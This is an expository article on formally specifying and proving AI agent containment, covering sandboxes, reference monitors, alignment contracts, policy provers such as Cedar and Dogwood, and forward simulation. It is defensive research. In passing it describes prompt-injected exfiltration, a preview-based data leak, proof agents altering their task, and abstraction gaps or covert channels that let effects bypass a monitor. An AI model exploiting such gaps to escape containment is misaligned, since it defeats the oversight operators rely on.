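# Formal refinement for AI agent containment: stating the permitted effects and proving that a mechanism enforces them

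## Background: agents, sandboxes and proofs about software

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act, for example by reading and editing files, running programs or sending requests over a network. An effect is anything the agent does that is visible outside it. Containing an agent means limiting which effects can happen, whatever the model attempts, and the mechanism is the software or hardware that enforces those limits. Engineers mostly gain confidence in a mechanism by reviewing it and attacking it. Formal refinement gives stronger assurance through proof. It involves writing an abstract specification, which describes the permitted behaviour mathematically but not how it is enforced, and then proving that the specification allows everything the mechanism can do. If it does, the mechanism refines the specification.

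Interest in hard limits comes partly from experience with softer ones. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of the company's coding agent approved roughly 93% of permission requests, and paid less attention the more requests they saw. A classifier that now handles many of the approvals still lets through about 17% of overeager actions. Both kinds of supervision miss some actions they should stop. Containment instead limits what the agent is able to do.

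### How an agent acts

A language model on its own produces only text. To make it an agent, a developer sends it the user's request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a format for its arguments. When the task calls for an action, the model's reply contains a tool call, a structured request that names one tool and fills in the arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own." The surrounding program, often called the harness, carries out the operation, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again. This agent loop repeats until the model returns a reply with no tool call.

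*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows one such call through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex offers the model a shell tool whose arguments include a command, a working directory and a time limit. In the example, the user wants a diagram added to a project's README file, and the model requests the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. Codex runs the command and passes the output back to the model.

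The program `cat` cannot reach the disk by itself either. Only the kernel, the core of the operating system, can do that. It runs in a privileged mode of the processor and controls memory, storage and network. A program gets the kernel to act by making a system call, which the Linux man page *syscalls(2)* defines as "the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel". `cat` makes one system call to open the file and others to read its contents and write them out. The effect happens when the kernel carries out these calls, two translations away from the model's text.

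An agent may have several routes to the outside, and restricting one does not restrict the others. Codex runs shell commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment for a program, but Bolin notes that this sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool. Tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting outside services, have to enforce their own limits.

An example policy lets a coding agent read files under the workspace folder `/work`, call two tools and take at most three steps, where a step is one pass through the agent loop. The tools are `search`, which finds text in the project, and `lint`, which looks for common programming mistakes. The agent may not do anything else, such as write a file, open a network connection or start a program of its own choosing. The example is based on the policy in *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) for PocketFlow,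 a small agent framework. That policy also allows reads only under a workspace root, allows calls only to listed tools, and limits the number of steps.

A specification represents each effect as a record called an event. The events of one run, in order, form a trace. Reading `/work/main.py`, calling `lint` and then reading `/work/util.py` gives a permitted trace. A trace that includes a read of the user's saved passwords is forbidden, and so is any trace with more than three events.

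### Where a limit can sit

The tool wrapper, the mechanism closest to the model, is ordinary code in the harness that inspects each tool call before running it. For the coding agent, a wrapper would compare the requested path with `/work`, the tool's name with the list of two, and a counter with three. The wrapper is easy to write because it works in the same terms as the policy, but it controls only what passes through it. Once `lint` is running, it makes its own system calls, which the wrapper does not inspect.

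A seccomp filter works at that lower level. It is a small program that a process gives to the Linux kernel, which runs it on every system call the process makes and allows the call, refuses it or kills the process. The filter can read the call's number and the raw values of its arguments, but it cannot follow a pointer into memory, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*. A file's name is stored in memory behind such a pointer, so a filter can forbid opening files altogether but cannot tell `/work/main.py` from any other file. The documentation also states that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox".

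Landlock, another Linux feature, can restrict access to files. In *Landlock*, Salaün (2026) explains that a process gives up access to everything of a given kind except the file hierarchies, network ports and other resources it lists. Its later child processes inherit the restriction, and none of them can lift it. The coding agent's harness could use Landlock to confine reads to `/work` and the file that contains `lint`, which the kernel has to read to run the program. Salaün's sample policy grants read and execute access to `/usr`, where Linux keeps most of its programs.

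*NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017) defines a container roughly as a way to give an application its own view of the operating system, so that the application sees and affects only itself while still using the host's kernel. A hypervisor manages whole guest operating systems on one machine and controls the flow of instructions between them and the physical hardware, according to NIST's glossary entry for *hypervisor*. Each guest, or virtual machine, has its own kernel. Commercial products mix these mechanisms. Anthropic runs code for its chat service in containers, gives its coding agent a sandbox built from features of the user's operating system, and runs the code that its office agent executes inside a virtual machine.

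These layers represent actions differently. A wrapper handles tool names and paths, a seccomp filter handles system call numbers, and a hypervisor handles instructions and memory. Enforcing the same policy at every layer requires an event mapping, which translates what the machine does at a given layer into the events that the specification names. This mapping takes some thought. In the `lint` and `/usr` example, the single permitted event "call `lint`" covers dozens of file reads outside the workspace.

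### The reference monitor

The classic account of what an enforcing mechanism must be like is *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force. It reports the work of a panel that had to find a way for people with different security clearances to share one computer. The panel assumed that a user might be hostile and could write and run any program. Containing an AI agent poses much the same problem.

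The panel proposed the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson draws the list as a matrix, with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and the allowed operations in the cells. The coding agent's row would have "read" under `/work`, "call" under `search` and `lint`, and blanks elsewhere. The matrix can't express the three-step limit, which depends on what the agent has already done, so a specification for agents also needs some state that records past actions.

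Anderson sets three requirements for any implementation of a reference monitor. The system must always invoke it, nobody may be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise they can't know that it meets the first two. The study applies these requirements to a commercial system of the day, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware kept each program inside its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitoring. But to read or write a device, a program called on the operating system's supervisor, which mostly ran with that memory check switched off, so the system did not always invoke the monitor. Even if the supervisor counts as part of the monitor, it and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely. Anderson's only evidence of tampering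 is the number of successful break-ins.

The requirement that the system always invoke the monitor, so that no effect bypasses it, is called complete mediation. Moon and Varshney call it effect exclusivity and explicitly assume it in their theorem. For Codex as Bolin describes it, a monitor on the shell tool alone would not meet this requirement.

Anderson also recommends that designers define the threat, then model an ideal system that withstands it, before designing the real system in increasing detail. At each stage, they formally demonstrate that the design is still faithful to the model. This process is refinement, although Anderson does not call it that.

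### Testing and proof

The Air Force already had teams that tried to break into its systems, and every attempt known to the panel had succeeded. Anderson argued that even if an attempt failed, the most anyone could say was that the system's security was unknown. A test covers only the inputs that somebody tried. There are more possible file paths than any test suite can hold, and an agent looking for a way around a check won't limit itself to the ones the testers thought of.

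A proof covers all inputs at once. For example, the wrapper's step counter starts at zero and goes up by one each time a step is allowed, and the wrapper blocks any step once the counter is at three. The claim that the counter never exceeds three is an invariant, a condition that must hold at every step of every run. Testing it would mean running the agent many times and watching the counter. To prove it, we note that the counter starts below three, and that if it does not exceed three before a step, it does not exceed three afterwards, because it goes up only from a value below three. The invariant therefore holds for runs of any length.

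A proof about real software involves thousands of such observations, most of them tedious, and people make mistakes in tedious arguments. In a machine-checked proof, a program verifies each inference. Z3 is an automatic solver suited to the small steps. For the counter, the programmer would have Z3 search for a whole number below three that exceeds three when one is added. If Z3 establishes that no such number exists, the step is proved. If it finds one, that number is a counterexample. On harder questions, it may stop without an answer. Dafny is a programming language in which the programmer writes a contract beside the code, stating what must be true before and after each piece runs. Dafny then turns the code and contract into logical formulas for a solver such as Z3. Lean and Isabelle are proof assistants, which suit theorems too intricate for a solver to settle unaided. Their users write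 out more of the argument themselves, and a small core program checks it against the rules of logic.

Testing is still useful alongside proof. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes a workflow in which a language model agent, under human supervision, first tests a contract on random inputs and later drafts a proof of it. Random testing takes little effort and can catch a contract that is plainly false. The step that verifies the whole proof also includes an audit for unstated assumptions.

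Language models now write proofs, but a checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who wrote it. The author must not be able to tamper with the checker or change the statement being proved. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) describes a system that keeps the verifier and the record of accepted proofs out of the proving agent's control. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) adds checks against an agent that simplifies or alters its task midway.

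Nobody can specify the behaviour of the language model inside an agent, so proofs about containment usually leave it unspecified. In Moon and Varshney's Dafny code, the model is a method with no body that may return any action of the declared type, and the proof must hold for every such action. Verification researchers call this havoc. The proof holds whether the model is helpful, confused or hostile, and replacing the model with a more capable one does not weaken it. However, the proof covers only actions the interface can express, and it would establish little if the interface had a single action that runs any shell command.

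### The trusted base

Every proof relies on a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but that the proof does not cover. Heiser's *seL4 whitepaper* defines a related security term, trusted computing base, as the part of a system that must operate correctly for the system to be secure. On a machine running Linux, that part includes a kernel of about 20 million lines of code, which Heiser estimates contains tens of thousands of bugs. Such a kernel seems very far from meeting Anderson's third demand.

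A formal proof reduces the trusted base but does not eliminate it. *seL4* describes the verification of the seL4 kernel, which has 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembler. The proof assumes that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code are correct. The components Moon and Varshney must trust include the policy itself, the mapping between events and real effects, the Dafny verifier and compiler, and a short piece of code that delivers the model's actions to the verified program. The attraction of the method is that the model and its training need not be trusted.

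The policy is on that list because a checker can confirm that a mechanism respects a policy, but not that the policy is the one its author needed. The mapping can also be wrong. If a name inside `/work` can lead to a file outside it, and the specification treats names as if they were files, the agent can read the outside file even though the proof is valid. This is an abstraction gap, a mismatch between the specification's model of the machine and the real machine that lets a forbidden effect occur. Some leaks leave no event at all, such as those through covert channels, which carry information by means such as timing.

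### One specification, several mechanisms

Engineers usually configure each layer separately, with a path check in the wrapper, a list of system calls in the filter and a set of visible folders in the container. Nothing guarantees that the three enforce the same limit. The central question about formal refinement for agents is whether engineers can instead write one specification of the permitted effects first, then prove that each mechanism satisfies it whatever the model does. For the coding agent, the specification would be a page of mathematics defining the folder, the two tools and the three steps. The wrapper, the filter and the kernel would each need a separate proof against it, typically by forward simulation, which matches every step of the mechanism with a permitted step of the specification.

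## Writing the permitted effects as an invariant

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) gives a mathematical format for containment policies, which it calls alignment contracts. The format is designed for agents that test websites for security holes at the owner's request. Such an agent has to send the kinds of request an attacker would send, so its operator can't just forbid attacks. The operator has to specify which machines the agent may probe, by which methods and how often, and who may receive the findings. In the paper's main example, the client permits tests of every subdomain of example.com, up to 10,000 requests in total. The agent may use only GET and HEAD, the two kinds of web request meant for retrieving information. It may not touch local files or start programs, and it may send its reports only to the operator's dashboard.

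### Events

Each effect becomes an event e = ⟨σ, p, t, i⟩, where σ is the class of effect, p is a record of its details, t is the time at which the monitor intercepts it, and i identifies the agent that attempted it. The web-testing contract uses three classes. A NET event is a network request, and its record holds the destination, port, protocol, method and size. An FS event is a file access, and its record holds the path and mode (read, write or execute). An EXEC event starts a program, and its record holds the program's arguments and a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the program file's contents, so a different program renamed `lint` would not pass for the real one.

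The actions of the coding agent from the previous section fit the same classes. Its read of `/work/main.py` is ⟨FS, {path: `/work/main.py`, mode: read}, t, i⟩, and its call to `lint` is an EXEC event with the hash of `lint`.

A policy can only refer to what the event records. The NET record has no field for the URL path, so the web-testing contract can't treat `/users` and `/admin` on one server differently. The record also omits the message content. Whoever writes a contract must also choose its level of detail. A single GET request normally involves an address lookup, a connection and an encryption handshake, which David and colleagues treat as one event. A lower-level contract that recorded these steps separately would need to allow each one, or the monitor would block every request.

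### The parts of a contract

A contract is a tuple C = ⟨S, A, F, B, D, Res, cost, flows⟩. The table defines each part and gives the value it would have for the coding agent.

| Part | Meaning | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| S (scope) | the targets the agent may act on | paths under `/work`; the hashes of `search` and `lint` |
| A (allowed effects) | the operations the agent may perform, with their details | reading a file; running a program |
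| F (forbidden effects) | exceptions that override A | none |
| Res, cost, B (budgets) | the resources to count, how much of each an event uses, and the total available | one resource, steps; each event costs 1; the total is 3 |
| flows, D (disclosure) | the kinds of data an event sends and their destinations, and which of these flows the operator permits | no flows |

Let τ be the trace so far. An event e is admissible after τ if it meets five clauses:

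1. Scope: the target of e is in S.
2. Allowed: the class and details of e are in A.
3. Not forbidden: the class and details of e are not in F.
4. Budget: for each resource r in Res, the cost of e plus the total cost of the events in τ is at most B(r).
5. Disclosure: for each pair in flows(e), consisting of a kind of data and a destination, D permits that kind of data to go there.

An operator who wanted to stop the coding agent from reading one file in the workspace, perhaps because it holds a password, could add reads of that file to F without changing the rest of the contract. The disclosure clause relies on the tool, or the software that builds the events, to declare that an event carries, say, a vulnerability report, because the monitor does not inspect the data.

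A trace satisfies the contract, written τ ⊨ C, if every event in it is admissible given the events before it. The monitor must maintain this invariant.

### One trace, step by step

Suppose the coding agent attempts five effects in a row.

| Attempt | Steps used so far | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read `/work/main.py` | 0 | allow |
| Run `lint` | 1 | allow |
| Read the user's saved passwords | 2 | deny (scope) |
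| Read `/work/util.py` | 2 | allow |
| Read `/work/test.py` | 3 | deny (budget) |

The attempt to read the passwords fails only because the file lies outside `/work`, since A allows file reads and one step is left in the budget. The monitor does not add denied events to the trace, so the failed attempt uses none of the budget and the agent can still read `/work/util.py`. The last attempt meets every clause except the budget, because 1 + 3 exceeds 3. A contract therefore limits how many effects happen but not how often the agent tries. To stop an agent after many refusals, an operator would need something outside the contract to count them.

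Some cases are less obvious for the web-testing agent. If it requests a page from api.example.com and the server redirects it to admin.example-corp.com, the monitor allows the original request but denies the one that follows the redirect, because the second server looks like the client's but isn't. A POST request to a server in scope fails the allowed clause. If a page contains hidden instructions to send the agent's findings to a stranger's server and the agent obeys, the request fails on scope, whatever the agent's reason for making it. After 9,999 requests, the monitor allows one more and denies the next because the budget has been used up.

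Writing the client's instructions in this form forces decisions that the English version leaves open. For example, a subdomain of example.com may point to another company's servers, or to a private address inside somebody's network. David and colleagues use a compiler to turn the pattern of names into a list of addresses and ports under fixed rules. The compiler rejects private addresses unless the operator has listed them, and the list stays fixed for a declared period. The contract's core format can't express some ordinary instructions, such as an end date for the engagement or a limit on requests per minute.

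### The enforcement theorem

David and colleagues define the monitor as a function that takes an attempted event e and the trace τ so far. It returns "allow" if e is admissible after τ and "deny" otherwise, and allowed events are appended to the trace. Let P be the sequence of events the agent attempts, and let Run(P) be the trace the monitor builds from P, starting from empty. The theorem is that Run(P) ⊨ C for every finite P.

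The proof is by induction on the number of attempts. With no attempts, the trace is empty and satisfies every contract, because it has no event that could break one. Suppose the trace τ after n attempts satisfies C, and the agent attempts another event e. If the monitor denies e, the trace is still τ. If the monitor allows e, then e was admissible after τ. Every event in τ was also admissible at its position, so the longer trace satisfies C. The trace therefore satisfies C after any number of attempts.

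The theorem needs no assumption about the model, because the model's only role in the argument is to produce P, and P can be any finite sequence of events. A model may observe which attempts fail and adapt, but its attempts still form some sequence P. Quantifying over every P serves the same purpose here as havoc in Moon and Varshney's proof.

The theorem is mathematically simple, because the monitor tests exactly the condition that satisfaction requires. Most of the difficulty lies in what David and colleagues call the Effect Observability Assumption, which combines complete mediation with a correct event mapping. Every real effect of the modelled classes must produce a correct event, that event must reach the monitor before the effect happens, and a denied effect must not happen. Lean has checked the theorem, but David and colleagues describe these conditions as obligations for whoever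 deploys the system. The conditions also limit where the monitor can run. A kernel hook can detect that a program is opening an encrypted connection, but not whether the request inside is a GET or a POST. A monitor for the web-testing contract therefore has to run in a tool wrapper or a proxy, where the request is readable.

The monitor must also be able to decide each case, and David and colleagues prove that it can if the individual tests, such as whether a target is in S, are computable. If the monitor keeps a running total for each resource, the budget check takes the same time throughout a run. This excludes the time needed to turn raw requests into events, which may well be longer than the check.

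### Which policies a monitor can enforce

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) is the standard account of what run-time monitoring can achieve. Schneider considered monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program when the next step would break the policy. Such a monitor can base its decision only on the finite sequence of steps taken so far in a single run, and stopping the run rules out everything that might have followed. Schneider concluded that a policy enforced this way must be a safety property, meaning that every violation shows up in some finite part of a single run.

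This excludes some policies that people care about. "The agent eventually finishes its task" is not a safety property, because an agent that hasn't finished yet might still finish later. Noninterference requires that changing a secret changes nothing an observer can see. That is a condition on pairs of runs, so no single run can violate it. There are also safety properties that a monitor can't enforce by stopping the program. A rule that a user must get access to a resource within ten seconds is a safety property, since a violation is clear once the ten seconds are up, but stopping the program can't prevent the violation because time keeps passing.

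Schneider described these monitors as automata. For the coding agent, the automaton would have four states, one for each number of steps taken, from zero to three. A permitted read or call moves it to the next state. It has no move for a read outside `/work`, and no moves from the last state. If the program attempts a step that has no move, the monitor stops the program.

Contracts fit this account because once a trace breaks a contract, the part up to and including the first inadmissible event is already a violation, and nothing the agent does later can undo it. David and colleagues prove this for finite traces and do not claim it for infinite ones. Unlike Schneider's monitor, theirs suppresses the offending event and lets the agent continue. They note that more powerful monitors, which can edit the sequence of events, can enforce some policies that are not safety properties. Contracts do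 not need such monitors. However, a monitor can't enforce a policy that depends on something it can't observe.

### Why tools cannot all be certified in advance

Run-time checks may refuse an effect when the agent is halfway through a job. It would be more convenient to check each tool once, before the agent uses it, and certify that it will never attempt a forbidden effect. However, David and colleagues show that no procedure can do this correctly for every tool if tools can be arbitrary programs.

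Their argument uses the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. For any program M and input x, one can build a tool T that ignores its own input and simulates M running on x. If the simulation finishes, T attempts a forbidden effect, such as writing a file. T therefore attempts a forbidden effect exactly when M stops on x. A procedure that could certify every tool correctly would solve the halting problem, so no such procedure can exist. The version that David and colleagues checked in Lean takes the construction of T as a premise and proves the rest.

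The result rules out a perfect certifier, but a cautious one that rejects any tool it can't analyze is still possible, as long as users accept that it will also reject some harmless tools. The result doesn't apply to tools written in a language too limited to simulate arbitrary programs.

A monitor avoids the problem because it never has to predict what a tool will do. When T attempts to write a file, the monitor can evaluate the five clauses for that single event, whose class and path are known. This is especially useful for agents that write and run programs during a task, as nobody could have examined those programs beforehand. The tool must still run where its effects reach the monitor. If it could load code into the kernel or drive the hardware directly, the enforcement theorem would no longer apply, so David and colleagues require new tools to run inside a sandbox that preserves complete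 mediation.

### Refinement between two policies

Organisations rarely have just one policy. A company might set limits for all its agents, and a team might then write a stricter policy for its own. Somebody has to make sure that the team's policy really is stricter. Refinement can hold between two policies just as it can between a mechanism and a specification. David and colleagues define it by comparing the parts. A contract C′ refines C, written C′ ⊑ C, if it meets seven clauses:

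1. S′ ⊆ S, so the scope of C′ is the same or narrower.
2. A′ ⊆ A, so C′ allows the same effects or fewer.
3. F ⊆ F′, so C′ forbids at least what C forbids.
4. B′(r) ≤ B(r) for every resource r, so no budget is larger.
5. D′ ⊆ D, so C′ permits the same disclosures or fewer.
6. Res ⊆ Res′, so C′ counts every resource that C counts.
7. cost′ = cost and flows′ = flows, so both contracts measure events in the same way.

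For example, a contract that confines the coding agent to `/work/src`, lets it run only `lint` and gives it two steps refines the original contract. The theorem depends on the last two clauses. Suppose a team's contract set the budget at two steps but counted each call to `lint` as zero steps. An agent could then read two files and call `lint` ten times without breaking the team's contract. Under the original contract, that run would use twelve steps when only three are allowed.

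The refinement theorem is that if C′ ⊑ C and τ ⊨ C′, then τ ⊨ C. To prove it, take any event in a trace that satisfies C′. Its target is in S′ and therefore in S. Its details are in A′ and therefore in A. They are not in F′, so they are not in its subset F. For each resource r that C counts, the total use so far is at most B′(r), which is at most B(r), and both contracts compute that total in the same way. D permits any disclosure that D′ permits. The event is therefore admissible under C. Since this holds for every event, the whole trace satisfies C.

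Combined with the enforcement theorem, this means that a monitor that enforces the stricter contract also guarantees the looser one, so the company can rely on its own policy without running a second monitor.

David and colleagues also define how to merge two contracts when neither refines the other. The merged contract keeps only the scope, allowed effects and permitted disclosures that the two contracts share, forbids every effect that either one forbids, and takes the smaller of each pair of budgets. If both contracts count the same resources and measure events in the same way, any trace that satisfies the merged contract satisfies both originals.

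The seven clauses are enough to guarantee that one contract is stricter than another, but a contract can be stricter without meeting them. For example, one contract might keep an agent out of the user's home folder by leaving the folder out of its scope, while another might include the folder and forbid every access to it. The two contracts could permit exactly the same traces, but the second does not refine the first because its scope is wider.

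### Asking a solver for a counterexample

A solver can compare the permitted actions directly, however the authors have arranged their rules. NVIDIA's OpenShell, an open system for running agents in sandboxes, includes a policy prover that works in this way. A GitHub issue by one of its developers, zredlined's *feat(policy): spike policy envelope and narrowness checks*, sets out the idea. The security team approves a maximum policy. When somebody proposes a new policy, the prover has Z3 search for an action x such that

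candidate_allows(x) AND NOT maximum_allows(x).

An action is a record of the requesting program, the host, the port, the protocol, the method, the path and a few other details. If Z3 finds an action that the proposal permits and the maximum does not, the proposal exceeds the maximum, and that action is the evidence. If Z3 proves that no such action exists, the proposal stays within the maximum for every action that the model can represent.

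Suppose the maximum lets `gh`, GitHub's command-line program, send GET requests to api.github.com for any path under `/repos/`, and a proposal asks for POST requests to the same paths. The query is then to find an x whose method is POST and whose path is under `/repos/`, and for which it is false that the method is GET and the path is under `/repos/`. Any POST request to such a path satisfies the query because its method is not GET. Z3 could return the sample counterexample in the issue, a POST request by `gh` to `/repos/NVIDIA/OpenShell/admin`. A reviewer can immediately see from it what the proposal would let the agent do.

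Suppose the maximum allows GET requests for `/repos/NVIDIA/OpenShell/issues/*`, where the asterisk stands for any single name, and the proposal covers only `/repos/NVIDIA/OpenShell/issues/123`. Z3 searches for a path that equals the one ending in `123` but doesn't match the pattern. No such path exists, so the query has no solution and the proposal is within the maximum.

A proposal can be within the maximum and still be too broad. If OpenShell blocks an agent's request for issue 123 and the agent then asks for access to every path on the server, a reviewer should probably be notified. The issue suggests a second query that finds what the proposal would add to the current policy, and a limit on how broad an addition can be without human review.

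The draft code that followed in June 2026, zredlined's *feat(policy): spike policy envelope and narrowness prover*, translates path patterns into constraints that Z3 can handle. It also distinguishes inspected web requests from raw connections. A maximum that allows only certain web requests to a server does not cover a proposal for a raw connection to the same server, because a raw connection could carry any request. The draft does not handle every feature of OpenShell's policies. One of the planned test cases has a maximum that allows everything except POST requests under `/admin/`, and a proposal to allow such a request. The proposal exceeds the maximum, but the draft returns "unsupported" because it does not model deny rules. It gives the same answer for rules about query parameters and ranges of network addresses. This is safe because an unsupported proposal is not approved automatically.

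NVIDIA's *OpenShell* page describes the prover as checking "modeled permissions". A separate component, the supervisor, inspects the agent's outgoing requests and blocks those that break the policy. A proof that the proposed policy stays within the maximum policy is no evidence that the supervisor works correctly. If the supervisor misread a POST request as a GET, it could let through a request that both policies forbid.

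Solvers can also check whether two versions of a rule mean the same thing. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) introduces a verifier for policies written in CEL, a small language for conditions. In its example, the original rule allows ports 80 and 443 in production. A rewritten version drops the parentheses that tie the production condition to both ports, so it allows port 443 everywhere. The mistake is easy to miss when reading the rule, and a test suite would catch it only if it tried port 443 outside production.

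### Cedar

Comparing policies automatically is easier in a language designed for it, such as Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services (AWS). A Cedar rule permits or forbids an action by a given user or program on a given resource, sometimes under further conditions. A request succeeds only if some rule permits it and no rule forbids it. In Amazon's AgentCore service, a gateway between agents and their tools evaluates Cedar policies before any tool runs. Once a policy is attached, the gateway blocks every tool call that the rules don't permit. AWS says it chose Cedar because people can read the policies and software can analyse them.

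*Cedar* (Cutler et al., 2024) presents a policy language kept small enough to translate completely into logical formulas for an SMT solver, such as Z3. The translation is sound and complete, so if the solver reports that a new set of policies permits nothing beyond the old set, this is true, and any counterexample it reports is real. A general-purpose programming language could not offer this guarantee, for much the same reason that nobody can certify arbitrary tools. Cedar has no loops, so evaluating a policy always terminates.

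The team also wrote a model of Cedar in Lean and proved properties of it, for instance that a forbid rule always overrides a permit rule. These proofs cover the model, but customers use a separate Rust program, which the team compares with the model by running both on many random inputs. Disselkoen and colleagues report in *How We Built Cedar* (2024) that work on the proofs exposed 4 bugs and that random testing found another 21. These numbers are a fair indication of how much can go wrong between a proved model and the code people run, even in a carefully designed system.

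OpenShell is also adopting Cedar. In *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, Raman (2026) cites as reasons a procedure for comparing policies that always reaches an answer and the prospect of rules about the order of events.

### Rules about the history of a run

Cedar evaluates each request on its own, so a Cedar policy cannot count the coding agent's three steps. Anderson's access matrix had the same limitation. Rules about an agent's history appeared early in work on agent security. Invariant Labs' *Agents with Formal Security Guarantees* (2024) describes a policy language in which a rule can forbid one tool call once another has occurred, such as running code after reading an untrusted email. The company had found that two widely used agents could leak data even though they sent messages only to their own users. The chat service automatically opened links in those messages to show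 a preview, so the messages did not stay private as assumed. The providers fixed the flaw. The corresponding rule in the policy language forbids messages with previews switched on once the agent has read from an outside document. The rule works only because the record of a message includes whether previews are on.

In 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar for this purpose. Dogwood's rules, unlike Cedar's, can refer to what the agent has already done, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026). According to AWS's documentation, Dogwood keeps Cedar's permit and forbid rules and denies requests by default. The rules apply to the events of a session, so the session limits how far back they can refer. *Tether* (2026) also keeps state between an agent's actions, using its own policy language for operating-system-level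 monitoring.

Dogwood also governs Strands Box, an AWS sandbox for agents. Zorz (2026), in *Strands Box*, gives examples of its rules. An agent may publish its code only after the tests have passed. It may spend at most $100 a day through a payment service. After reading a file from a customer data folder, it may send no more web requests. An agent that responds to system failures may post to the chat service Slack up to three times in ten minutes, and a fourth post gets an error that names the rule.

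Some of these rules go beyond what the contracts of David and colleagues can express. A contract uses the history only to add up costs, which is enough for a fixed spending cap over a whole run. It does not record the order of events, and a limit of three posts in any ten minutes would need windowed budgets, which David and colleagues leave as an extension. The Dogwood rules are still safety properties. The fourth post in ten minutes, or a web request after access to the customer file, completes a violation that is visible in the trace at that moment, so a monitor can block it.

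Such rules work only if the history is complete. Strands Box sends shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic through four checkpoints that write to one shared record, so a rule about customer files applies whether a shell command or a Python script reads them. But users can also give the agent direct access to chosen files. The operating system enforces the limits of that access, and reads of those files never enter the record. If the customer data were among them, the agent could read it without triggering the ban on later web requests.

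Good rules can be hard to write. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Greenlight, a service that AWS released as a preview in December 2026. A language model drafts policies from a company's documents and records of tool calls. Greenlight then uses automated reasoning to find both conflicting rules and any routes to resources that the agent should not reach. Before accepting a change, the company can see which past calls the change would have blocked. These checks may still miss a rule that is consistent but stricter or looser than the company intended, which is presumably why people have to approve the policies.

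The AgentCore gateway or Strands Box then enforces the approved policies, but the reasoning about the policies does not cover that software. Strands Box has to interpret shell commands and Python programs correctly to determine what an agent is attempting. Marc Brooker of AWS told Zorz that the company had tested this code heavily, but that it is complex and "bugs could mean bypassed policy".

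## How a refinement proof ties a mechanism to the specification

David and colleagues' monitor is easy to prove correct because it evaluates the contract itself. Most mechanisms do not evaluate their specification directly. A tool wrapper may count down the steps remaining while the specification counts up the steps used, and a system-call filter handles system calls rather than tool calls. Forward simulation is a way to prove that a mechanism stays within the specification even when the two represent state or actions differently.

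### Origins

Refinement proofs grew out of stepwise refinement, a way of writing programs that Edsger Dijkstra and Niklaus Wirth developed. A programmer starts from a specification and turns it into a program through a series of small changes, each of which should preserve correctness. Many of these changes are too complicated to judge by intuition. *Correctness Preserving Program Refinements* (Back, 1980), a revision of Back's 1978 thesis, *On the correctness of refinement steps in program development*, presents a logic for proving them correct. Back treated refinement as a transitive relation between two versions of a program, so if every version refines the one before it, the final program refines the original specification.

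Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner (1988), in *On the Refinement Calculus*, built on this work and wrote specifications and programs in a single language. In their calculus, one program refines another if it satisfies every specification that the other satisfies. For example, suppose a program may halve any number divisible by two and may divide by three any number divisible by three. Given 6, it may produce 3 or 2. A program that halves every even number always produces 3 from 6, and it refines the original because it only removes a choice. A containment specification also leaves some choices to the mechanism, such as whether to refuse a harmless request.

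An agent's harness keeps running and interacting, so a proof about it has to compare whole runs, not just final results. In *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, Abadi and Lamport (1988) say that one system implements a second if the second allows all of the first's externally visible behaviour. To prove this, they look for a refinement mapping, a function from the implementation's states to the specification's states. Each step of the implementation must correspond to a step of the specification or leave the specification's state unchanged, which they call stuttering. For a queue stored in an array, the mapping would take the array's contents to the queue they represent. The proof then examines single steps, which is much easier than reasoning about entire runs.

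Lynch and Vaandrager (1995), in *Forward and Backward Simulations*, brought many such techniques into one framework. Their forward simulation generalises the refinement mapping by letting one implementation state correspond to several specification states. They prove that if a forward simulation exists, every trace of the implementation is also a trace of the specification.

### Two systems and two relations

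Moon and Varshney adapt forward simulation to AI agents. They describe both the specification and the mechanism as labelled transition systems. Each system has states (including an initial state), actions that the AI can propose, events, and possible steps. The notation s —a/e→ s′ means that if the AI proposes action a in state s, the system may emit event e and move to state s′. The specification and the mechanism each have their own states and events but share one set of actions.

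For the coding agent, an action is a request to read some path or call some tool. The specification's state can be n, the number of steps used so far, which starts at 0. If n is below 3 and the agent proposes to read a path under `/work` or to call `search` or `lint`, the specification permits the corresponding event, which increases n by one. It also permits a refusal, which has no effect and leaves n unchanged. In every other case, it permits only a refusal.

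Suppose the wrapper stores a different number, `left`, which starts at 3. If `left` is above 0 and the request is for a path under `/work` or one of the two tools, the wrapper opens the file or starts the tool and subtracts 1 from `left`. Otherwise it returns an error to the model and doesn't change `left`.

Because the specification always permits a refusal, a stricter wrapper would also refine it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) likewise allows an implementation to block operations that the policy permits, although the agent then gets less useful work done. Everything the implementation allows must still correspond to something the policy permits. If the policy does not permit sending mail to Bob, the implementation must not deliver it, even if the agent has a valid credential for the mail service.

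Moon and Varshney require each system to have at least one step for every state and action. Without this requirement, a model could omit the wrapper's response to an awkward request, leaving no step to check. Morgan and colleagues encountered an extreme case, which they called a miracle, in which a statement refines every program but no computer can execute it.

Two relations connect the systems. For the coding agent, the state relation R pairs n with left when n + left = 3. The event relation Q pairs "read p" with opening the file p, "call t" with starting the tool t, and "no effect" with returning an error.

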